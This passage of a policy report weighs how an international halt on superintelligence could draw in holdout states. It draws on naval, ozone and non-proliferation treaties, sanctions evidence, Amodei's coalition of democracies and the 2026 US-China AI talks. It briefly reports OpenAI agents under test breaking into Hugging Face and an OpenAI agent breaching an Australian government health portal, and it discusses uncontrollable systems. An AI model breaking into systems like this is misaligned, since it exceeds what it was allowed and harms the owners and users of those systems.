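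Supporters saw the waiver as a way to bring a responsible holdout partly inside the rules, while critics thought it rewarded waiting. Pakistan soon asked for the same terms and was refused. The waiver has not led to the wave of withdrawals from the treaty that some feared. North Korea is still the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and it did so five years before the waiver. But this is weak evidence that exceptions are harmless, because most members had their own security reasons for staying without nuclear weapons.

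A coalition that restricts AI chips would be similarly tempted to exempt a large holdout with a useful market or location. Such a holdout can wait until the strongest member needs its help with something else. India's case also shows the danger of defining privileges by a date. If an AI agreement let today's frontier developers keep their models but forbade everyone else to build equivalents, the next capable state could join only on worse terms, much as India could.

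### Five navies and one exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 began with all the states it needed and nobody else. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy owned nearly all the world's modern battleships, and the treaty took effect once all five had ratified it. They capped their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Maximum tonnage |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
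| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so a small group of countries could do without an inspection body. Finke considers the treaty a relevant precedent for AI because it set numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist.

The navies competed in whatever the treaty did not limit. It capped the size and guns of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have, so they built cruisers as large as it allowed. Companies could respond to a cap on individual AI training runs in the same way, by doing many runs just below it or putting more effort into data and algorithms.

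Japan had accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American and British tonnage, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. By 1934 they had won the argument at home, and Japan demanded equality. When the United States and Britain refused, Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the treaty.

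Under the treaty, one state's notice of withdrawal ended the agreement for all five. In the twenty-state example, such a rule would keep every state in the agreement, but it did not stop Japan from leaving, because its leaders had come to want a larger fleet even if their rivals built more ships too. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

The naval treaty still gave its members about 14 years of limits on their most expensive weapons. Citing the treaty's relative success, Finke would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up. But a permanent ratio is risky if the second-ranked state expects to rise. An AI halt that froze the American lead over China would require Beijing to accept a similarly fixed ratio.

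Germany, which was not a party, also disturbed the balance. The peace treaty of 1919 already limited its warships to 10,000 tons, and in 1929 it began building a heavily armed ship that was officially within that limit. France answered with a new battlecruiser, and Italy then ordered battleships of its own. Ten years after the treaty was signed in 1922, its five founders were no longer enough to maintain the balance.

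### Where AI differs

Montreal, the quickest treaty in the table, took more than 15 months to enter into force after it was signed. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after the same delay a training cap would allow models that needed four times the cap when governments signed. After a delay of almost seven years, like Kyoto's, it would allow models that needed about 2,000 times the cap.

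Finke contrasts AI's fast, exponential progress with the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone. The ozone negotiators could begin with a convention that limited nothing and add restrictions later. For AI, Finke would start with restrictions and have a new organisation work out when members could safely relax them. Montreal's members can quickly tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list, because a vote binds all of them without another round of ratification. A proposal reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would have members meet at least once a year to revise the compute threshold, and without a rule like Montreal's, each revision could take years to ratify.

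Governments owned the warships and nuclear weapons that earlier arms treaties limited. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that signs a halt must also control firms that may be worth trillions of dollars. The Montreal Protocol and MARPOL show that treaties can govern private industry, but DuPont had other chemicals to sell and shipowners could keep operating with cleaner ships. A company whose business depends on ever more capable models has no obvious substitute. Finke expects developers to work hard to meet the conditions for lifting a halt, whether or not the danger has passed.

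Another reason non-proliferation is an awkward model is that the 1968 treaty let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons and tried to stop the spread to other countries. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a halt on superintelligence must bind superpowers and international companies too, because nobody would be allowed to build it first. MIRI prefers to compare the halt to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. That comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Washington and Beijing could never cooperate. However, the Soviet Union joined the alliance only after Germany had invaded it, and MIRI concedes that governments may not see the threat from AI as clear or external.

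Earlier treaties could also survive if a country cheated or refused to join. Four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have nuclear weapons, but most governments still value the treaty because many more states might have acquired them without it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, emissions fell, and the ozone layer's recovery was delayed only slightly. Under a halt on superintelligence, governments could not count on having five years to find a hidden project, and closing the site would be too late if the project had already produced a system that nobody could control.

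## What members can offer or threaten those who stay out

If members might discover a country's hidden project too late, they would much rather have that country inside the agreement and under inspection from the start. They can reward it for joining, withhold benefits while it stays out, or threaten to stop its AI work. How well these options work depends on the country. Three hypothetical holdouts illustrate the differences: a small state that owns few chips and rents computing power abroad, a rich state with 100,000 H100s in its own data centres but no chip factories, and a great power with nuclear weapons, frontier developers and its own chip industry.

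The table gives a rough judgement of how much each instrument would sway them.

| Instrument | Members it needs | Small state | Rich state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing power and safe models | The United States, which has most of the chips | Strong | Weak | None |
| Money and technical aid | A few rich states | Strong | None | None |
| Access to markets for goods | At least two of the largest markets | Strong | Depends on its exports | Weak |
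| Bans on outsiders' AI services | The largest markets | Weak, as it sells little AI | Moderate | Moderate |
| Refusal of new chips | The chip suppliers | Strong | Slow, as it keeps its stock | Weak |
| Duty not to assist outside research | Home states of cloud companies, investors and researchers | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Limits on researchers' movement | States where leading researchers live | Weak, as few would go there | Moderate | Weak |
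| Sanctions | Main trading partners and financial centres | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage or force | One state able to do it and others that tolerate it | Strong, but rarely needed | Moderate | Too dangerous |

### Computing power, money and help with inspections

MIRI considers access to the coalition's computing clusters a natural reward for joining. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The small state would therefore lose its rented servers if it stayed out and get supervised ones if it joined. The rich state already has chips and would have to open them to inspectors if it joined, so for that state the offer is closer to a drawback than a reward.

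Access to members' models is worth less than access to their chips, because if a halt froze progress, outsiders could still download open-weight models that were nearly as good.

Aid costs less than the other instruments, and it won over India and China in the ozone negotiations. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that leading AI states may favour sharing the benefits of AI because doing so could win their companies more of the world market. That self-interest makes their promise to share more believable, though a recipient might still worry that members could later cut off its computing power.

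Aid also helps with the cost of monitoring, one of several obstacles MIRI expects a partial agreement to face. Members have to monitor every outsider, and early on there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, so governments have a reason to wait before joining. Monitoring would be hardest for small countries, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity to build on. MIRI proposes that the United States and China do much of the work at first and that richer members share the costs later.

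### A certificate for each country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for using trade. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. One possible standard would require governments to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The compute threshold is the same as MIRI's cap, but a company could exceed it with a licence.

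Certified states would refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country was used anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. A government that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish violations itself.

Civil aviation is a model for combining threats with offers of help. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines but can't ground them. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets has to comply with at least some of the standards. Countries can also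 get help with oversight. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

Trager and colleagues point out that airline accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries on their rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering.

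Each government would normally prefer that others bear the cost of penalising a holdout. The stronger version of the proposal addresses this by certifying a country only if its own law contains the trade restrictions. A government that wanted to spare a holdout would then have to risk losing its own certificate or persuade the other members to change the rules. This could make the penalties in a climate club or a similar arrangement more credible.

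However, the same rule makes the scheme fragile. If a large market left, the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues accept that if a few key markets left, they could set off a cascade that leaves only voluntary restrictions or none.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a few major players could start the organisation and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. The United States, the European Union and China are the obvious candidates. If two of them took part, few exporters could do without both markets, whereas many could sell elsewhere if only one did.

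Enforcement would be harder than in aviation, because officials can see an airliner when it lands, but a customs officer can't tell which AI model was used to design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They argue that world trade law allows restrictions for safety and security, although members might have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

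The small state would probably seek a certificate quickly if it relied on exports, and so would the rich state if it made electronics. If the rich state sold oil instead, members would have to refuse the oil to put pressure on it. The plan does very little about the great power, because it leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. It suits an agreement on testing and licensing much better than one to halt superintelligence.

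There is some evidence that trade makes treaties work. Trager et al. and Scholefield et al. both rely on a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that trade and finance treaties had done better. But governments usually sign trade treaties because they want the trade, so they might have complied anyway.

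### Services, assistance and researchers

A company outside the agreement can undercut members' companies because it doesn't pay for safety work or monitoring. MIRI expects the companies at a disadvantage to lobby their governments against joining, and proposes that members ban AI services from outside countries. Members could enforce the ban by blocking payments and business contracts, which is more practical than inspecting goods such as washing machines. But their companies would still face the cheaper competitor in other markets, and the ban would do little about free models that anyone can download.

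The draft by Scher and colleagues also forbids members from assisting prohibited research anywhere. They may not fund it, host it, teach it, publish it or supply tools for it. The wording covers a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. For the ban to work, the members must include the countries with the main cloud companies, investors and research groups. A small state outside the agreement depends on all of these and would have great difficulty continuing such research without them, but a great power has its own.

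Researchers can leave, however, and a few could greatly help a programme short of expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. The rich state is the main concern because it could offer both high salaries and chips. The draft would have officials interview researchers and monitor where they work. MIRI adds that people who move abroad to do forbidden work should know they risk arrest, and that governments should discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries.

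Paying researchers to stay may work better than threatening them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. MIRI's proposal would likewise fund jobs in safer research. International human-rights law generally lets people leave any country, with exceptions for national security, so a broad travel ban would face challenges in court. A ban would also come too late for anyone who moved while governments were still negotiating.

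### How often sanctions work

Sanctions are the next step in MIRI's plan, and the evidence on them is discouraging. Political Capital (2022), a Hungarian think tank, cites a study that found their success rate rising until 1995 and then falling to around 30%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as success. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined a well-known collection of 115 cases and accepted only five of its 40 claimed successes, mostly because force or another factor seemed to have decided the outcome.

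Sanctions also work better when the demand is smaller. Political Capital notes that governments using them achieve modest goals fairly often but rarely bring down a regime. Asking a country to accept inspectors is a modest demand if it has no AI programme, but an enormous one if its leaders believe their AI programme will make them the strongest power in the world.

A wider coalition probably makes sanctions more likely to work. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, note that studies of older data kept finding that sanctions by one country succeeded more often than sanctions by several. This may be because governments assemble large coalitions mainly for the hardest cases. Using newer data that also covered threats of sanctions, Bapat and Morgan found that sanctions by several countries were more likely to succeed. CSIS's *The Story of Sanctions*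 reaches the same conclusion from later research, and adds that sanctions work better when big countries impose them on small ones than the reverse. It cites the American embargo of Cuba as a failure because it has not achieved its political goals in more than 60 years.

The economic damage from sanctions also depends on how many countries impose them. The economists Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier estimated in 2015 that United Nations sanctions cut the target's economic output by about 25% over ten years. They estimated a cut of about 13% for sanctions by the United States alone, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

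Damage from sanctions doesn't reliably change policy. *International Economic Sanctions*, a study of cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, concludes that gradual escalation and weak enforcement give targets time to adapt. This is a problem for MIRI's proposed penalties, which start mild and get harsher so that members use force only as a last resort. Sabatini and Isard (2025) found that governments and companies struggle to enforce sanctions when several jurisdictions each impose their own. A single list of penalties that every member had to apply at once would avoid some of this difficulty.

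Sanctions can fail even when large countries impose them on a small, poor one. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the resulting sanctions were not enough to stop its nuclear programme. The rich state would have more trade to lose than North Korea did, but also more money to hold out with. Sanctions against the great power would cost members so much that many might refuse to take part.

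### Sabotage and force

If other measures fail, the draft by Scher and colleagues allows "protective actions" against anyone, member or not, who is working towards superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks on a project to seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft sets several conditions:

- There must be credible evidence, and the action must be necessary and proportionate.
- The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, as soon as security permits.
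- It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext to change the government.
- It must stop once the threat has gone.

Other members promise not to treat such an action as aggression. One capable state could therefore act alone, as long as the others tolerate it. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That right applies when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would doubt that a training run counts as one.

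The main purpose of threatening sabotage is to deter a dash, in which a state tries to reach superintelligence because it thinks it can do so before anyone stops it. Sabotage lowers the odds that a dash will succeed. With the values in Aarne and Petrie's example, a state with a 90% chance of winning would value a dash at about 1.2, compared with 1 for the agreement. If it thought saboteurs had more than about an 18% chance of stopping it, it should keep to the agreement.

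MIRI doesn't expect this to deter everyone. Some leaders may want the prize so much that they ignore the odds, in which case members would have to make the project physically impossible. In its essay on partial adoption, MIRI also accepts that members with chips of their own might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that they could stop a dash.

Threats of force might start the war they are meant to prevent. A holdout that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its chips underground, put them near civilians or hurry to finish its work. Members would then have less evidence and less time, and could strike a harmless data centre by mistake. Scher and colleagues themselves describe protective actions as escalatory. A holdout could still retaliate, because the promise not to do so binds only members.

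Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply to this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think members can avoid most miscalculation by saying plainly in advance that they would use force. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believed their survival depended on stopping superintelligence, even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't test them. If a leader did, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a limited strike, or even a war, to save humanity. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

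Their reply is fairly convincing for the small state and the rich one. A clear warning reduces doubt about what members would do, although it doesn't help members find out what is happening inside a building. The reply is much weaker for the great power. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when it was struck, and nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it acquired nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A government that put the risk at 10% could agree that a halt was wise and still refuse to risk a nuclear war over it. Members therefore have no good substitute for the great power's consent.

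### Leaving after joining

A state that joins and later leaves may be more dangerous than one that never joined, because the coalition would include the countries with most of the world's AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but requires 12 months' notice. That is much longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention or the four months Finke recommends.

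During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others confirm that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. It must transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. It remains subject to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such demanding terms.

A government that left to race would have no reason to cooperate. It could send the inspectors home, and a large data centre could then exceed the draft's training cap within hours. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, left out of the draft, that would be in place before a dispute began. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could also make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, or put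 important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

The terms for leaving also affect who joins. The small state has few chips to lose, but the rich state might have spent several billion dollars on its 100,000 H100s, and under the draft it could never take them back out of the agreement. To persuade it to join, members might have to offer to buy the chips if it later leaves, or credibly threaten to make them useless if it stays out.

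## Whether China should be a founding member or be drawn in later

Rewards and threats work poorly on China because it is a great power with its own chips and nuclear weapons, so the founders of an AI agreement have to decide when to bring it in. One plan starts with the democracies, which would agree on common rules, control the supply of chips and wait for others to want to join. The other starts with the United States and China, because either could defeat a halt to AI development from outside the agreement.

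### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for starting with the democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks AI will soon be the main source of any country's military and economic power. He imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, and a government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and so on. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he wants the strongest countries to be democracies.

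The democracies lead China by about seven months, and export controls would have to stretch that gap roughly fivefold to give them a three-year lead. A shorter lead might be enough if AI begins to speed up AI research, because each month would then bring more progress, but nobody knows how short it could be.

The plan also assumes that the coalition's members control what AI developers need, which is largely true of chips and the machines that make them. But some useful partners aren't democracies. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The London think tank Chatham House calls the group a "coalition of capabilities", held together by economic interest more than common values. Amodei's coalition would have to relax its standards for such states or do without them.

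Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also share AI's economic benefits and defend each other against AI-assisted attacks, while each country kept authority over its own affairs. Amodei expects like-minded democracies to join first. Others would follow as the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out grew. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

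This could work well on a small state that rents its computing power. China would have to give up much more, because Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Chinese government might one day accept inspectors in its data centres, but it is very unlikely to let foreign governments limit how the Communist Party rules. If some countries never join, Amodei expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" them. That is a reasonable fallback for someone whose main fear is that an autocracy wins the race, but it can't support a halt, because the members would have to keep racing. Amodei accepts that AI may eventually need much stricter controls, like those on nuclear material, but he doesn't explain how China would come under them.

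Denying chips to China also changes what each side would accept. In Aarne and Petrie's example, an even-handed agreement is worth 1. If chip controls raised the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the value of racing would rise from 1.08 to about 1.2 for the leader and fall from 0.27 to 0.14 for the rival. China would then have more reason to accept almost any terms, but the coalition would have less reason to offer fair ones. The example gives losing a value of zero, so it probably exaggerates how eager a trailing China would be to agree.

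Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from the chip controls in his plan because they hold back Chinese competitors such as Alibaba. His call for mandatory testing is less self-serving, since Anthropic's own models would have to pass. Anthropic's stake in chip controls is a good reason to judge them on evidence from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### What the G7 could contribute

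The G7 is the obvious existing group to build such a coalition around. It includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Britain has one of the most experienced government testing bodies, Germany and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, and France and Canada have their own model developers. The seven also have some practice at working together on AI, having agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced systems.

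But the G7 does not include Taiwan or South Korea, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union. The G7 also has no permanent staff, cannot bind its members, and includes no developing country.

Its members also disagree about how much to regulate. Chatham House says industry pressure and fear of an American backlash have shifted the EU's attention from safety to competitiveness. France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for foundation models, and Britain put American investment ahead of the AI regulation it had promised. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the EU called for mandatory testing and outside review of frontier models. Germany and Canada signed, but the United States, Britain and Japan did not, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

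The United States would not meet the standard that Amodei wants the coalition to spread. He proposes mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead asks for a voluntary framework, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The American government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

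If the United States didn't go along, the other six G7 members could do little about what American companies build. They would still have German optics, Japanese chemicals and large markets, and companies do respond to market rules. Most major AI companies agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Without the United States, the G7 could therefore influence how companies test and sell their models, but it couldn't enforce a halt.

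### Verification and legitimacy

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). Ryan agrees that governments need the power to stop dangerous models but thinks a closed group of states is the wrong way to use that power internationally. A pathogen designed with AI or an AI system that escaped control would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

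Ryan argues that verification requires inspectors where the risks are, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust, and that the rules will be legitimate only if the governments expected to obey them have helped to write them. He notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that an epidemic could quickly overwhelm. He would start with a UN General Assembly process on verification. Later, a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

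The legitimacy argument is fairly strong for developing countries, whose police and customs officers would have to help enforce a halt. The verification argument is weaker, because inspectors can enter Chinese data centres only if China agrees, whichever plan the founders choose. Founding membership might make Beijing more willing to agree, but it doesn't guarantee access. Ryan concedes that verification is hard and recalls that the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start early.

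Chatham House warns that seeking consensus through the UN can reduce an agreement to what the most reluctant government will accept, and that government might well be the American one.

Ryan also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends. The Soviet Union was a founding member, but the treaty was useful long before China joined, because China already had nuclear weapons and the treaty's main purpose was to stop other countries from getting them. An agreement on testing standards could probably survive a similar wait for China, but a halt could not, because China would be free to build what the members had given up.

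### Whether exclusion makes China race

Another objection is that a coalition against China would push it to make its own chips and develop AI faster. The coalition would then lose its leverage and face a more frightened rival.

China is certainly trying to replace foreign chips, and it seems to want independence even from those it can buy. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s that American licences allow them to buy, because China was building its own chip industry. He called that industry "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, ending the controls might not end the drive for self-sufficiency, and the controls still work in the meantime. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but the estimates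 of Huawei's output support him.

How a wider gap would affect China's willingness to negotiate is less clear. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, VOA reported. This suggests that a bigger American lead might help. But the laboratory race game and Roussel and colleagues' model suggest that a bigger lead would make the laggard harder to persuade.

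Chip controls have not ended diplomacy so far. The US Commerce Department restricted rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump three days later and called for coordination on AI's risks. Diplomacy may in turn weaken the controls. Trump had held off on tougher chip restrictions and suggested that he didn't want to insult China, according to an AP report carried in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Amodei's plan needs the US to deny China chips consistently for years, which would be hard for a president who also wants China to buy more American farm products.

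### The case for starting with both powers

An agreement that began with the United States and China, like the MIRI draft, would cover nearly every frontier developer from the first day.

The United States and China also share some fears. GCSP finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't control. A Chinese standards body has a special tier for systems trained with around 10²⁶ operations. California uses the same threshold, and a draft bill in the US Congress would use a similar one. In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

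Similar lists of dangers are weak evidence that either government would accept limits. Many of the texts are drafts, guidance or company policies, and a government can agree that a system is dangerous while still wanting to build it first.

China says it wants wide participation. Asked on 16 November about the new supply-chain declaration by the United States and nine partners, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, 2026). A coalition of democracies would be such a grouping. But China gives up little by taking this position, since it has its own AI organisation and is happy to hold talks with Washington that exclude everyone else.

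In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper from March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues explain why the United States and China have not gone further. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its training methods or to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that neither government could currently agree to enforceable limits.

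Both obstacles look serious but not permanent. American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of a system, so a president who feared such an accident would have a reason to accept mutual limits, though Trump doesn't seem to fear it enough. As for China's objection, inspectors could verify a cap on training by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without seeing any model weights. China could still object to inspectors near its military computers, but negotiators would have a proposal to start from.

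Wilkinson and colleagues think serious cooperation may have to wait for a crisis, as when the Chernobyl disaster led to new rules on nuclear safety. They recommend that governments draft treaties in advance, set up private channels between officials and give their AI testing institutes a formal role in emergencies. These preparations are sensible, but if the crisis were a superintelligence that nobody could control, it would be too late to cooperate.

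### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. The American account emphasised deals, while the Chinese account emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. The two governments' accounts of the later AI talks also differ.

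| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Not operating by 16 November |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Next round due in November |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning the military | No explanation of how it would work |
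| Minimum safeguards | Both leaders want them, according to Trump | Xi called for coordination on safety risks | No definition |
| Limits on developing AI | None | None | None |

The September agreement came two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Shortly before the summit, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York and discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents. This fits, on a small scale, Chatham House's prediction that governments cooperate after something goes wrong. But Bessent had already promised a protocol in May, so the break-in may only have sped up something both governments already wanted.

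Neither Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) nor the White House fact sheet that Stan quotes defines an incident. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The United States and China could not quite agree on a name for the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders would call it "super intelligence", while China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The name itself hardly matters, but negotiators who can't agree on one will find it much harder to define a dangerous training run.

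Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An American government with this view would not found a halt agreement with either China or the other democracies.

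By mid-November the incident channel was still not working, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Bessent hoped to use the Shenzhen talks to work out how the two sides would warn each other.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November settled little of this in public. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks. It doesn't mention the incident channel. The two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could cover AI. According to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a report by the Romanian outlet Realitatea, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

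Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as a major achievement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement but is less well documented.

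Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting. Their joint declaration covered strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform. Putin said afterwards that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI, according to iDNES.cz's Czech-language report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

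Everything the two governments agreed in 2026 is of the least demanding kind, in which neither gives up any AI. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. They do show that China can be a founding member of an agreement while the United States restricts its access to chips. Nobody has yet tested whether China would accept limits on its AI under the same restrictions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

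### The countries outside the room

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, complains that the two powers have set up a private forum that excludes the other 191 UN members. It worries that talks about stability between two countries could turn into rules for everyone. The Straits Times reported that the Shenzhen summit revived a broader fear that the great powers would divide the world into spheres of influence.

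The Tribune expects Washington and Beijing to compete for markets, which would give other countries some protection by making it harder for the two to act together against them. It wants India and others to use the leverage this gives them now, while the meaning of "incident" is still undecided.

Even an incident channel can leave out a government that needs it. According to VOA, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A channel between the US and China would not have carried a warning to Australia. The two governments could fix this fairly easily by agreeing to pass warnings on to any affected country.

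If the United States and China founded a halt alone, they would depend on countries they had left out. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies would have to give up sales, and officials in Malaysia and Singapore would have to monitor data centres. The Dutch trade minister has already objected to taking orders from Washington, and joint orders from Washington and Beijing would probably be no more welcome. The two powers could negotiate the training limits between themselves, since they would give up the most, and work out the export and inspection rules with the supplier and host countries from the start.

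## Whether middle powers could start without the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is offering to start a halt, so the supplier and host countries could wait a long time for either to invite them. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published a plan in which middle powers would begin on their own and then press both superpowers to join.

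Most middle powers can't compete in a race to superintelligence, and none can stop the race alone. ControlAI says this leaves them with a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes the winner will respect its independence. The bet fails if the winner loses control of its AI, and the country has almost no say over whether that happens. ControlAI concludes that most middle powers would do better to stop everyone, including their own allies, from building superintelligence.

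### How ControlAI's plan would work

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone, and other governments would learn which ones were willing to join.

Members would also adopt a system of limits and inspections. ControlAI suggests using Articles IV to IX of the halt agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, so members would accept the same limits they wanted to impose on others.

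The plan has three ways of putting pressure on outsiders:

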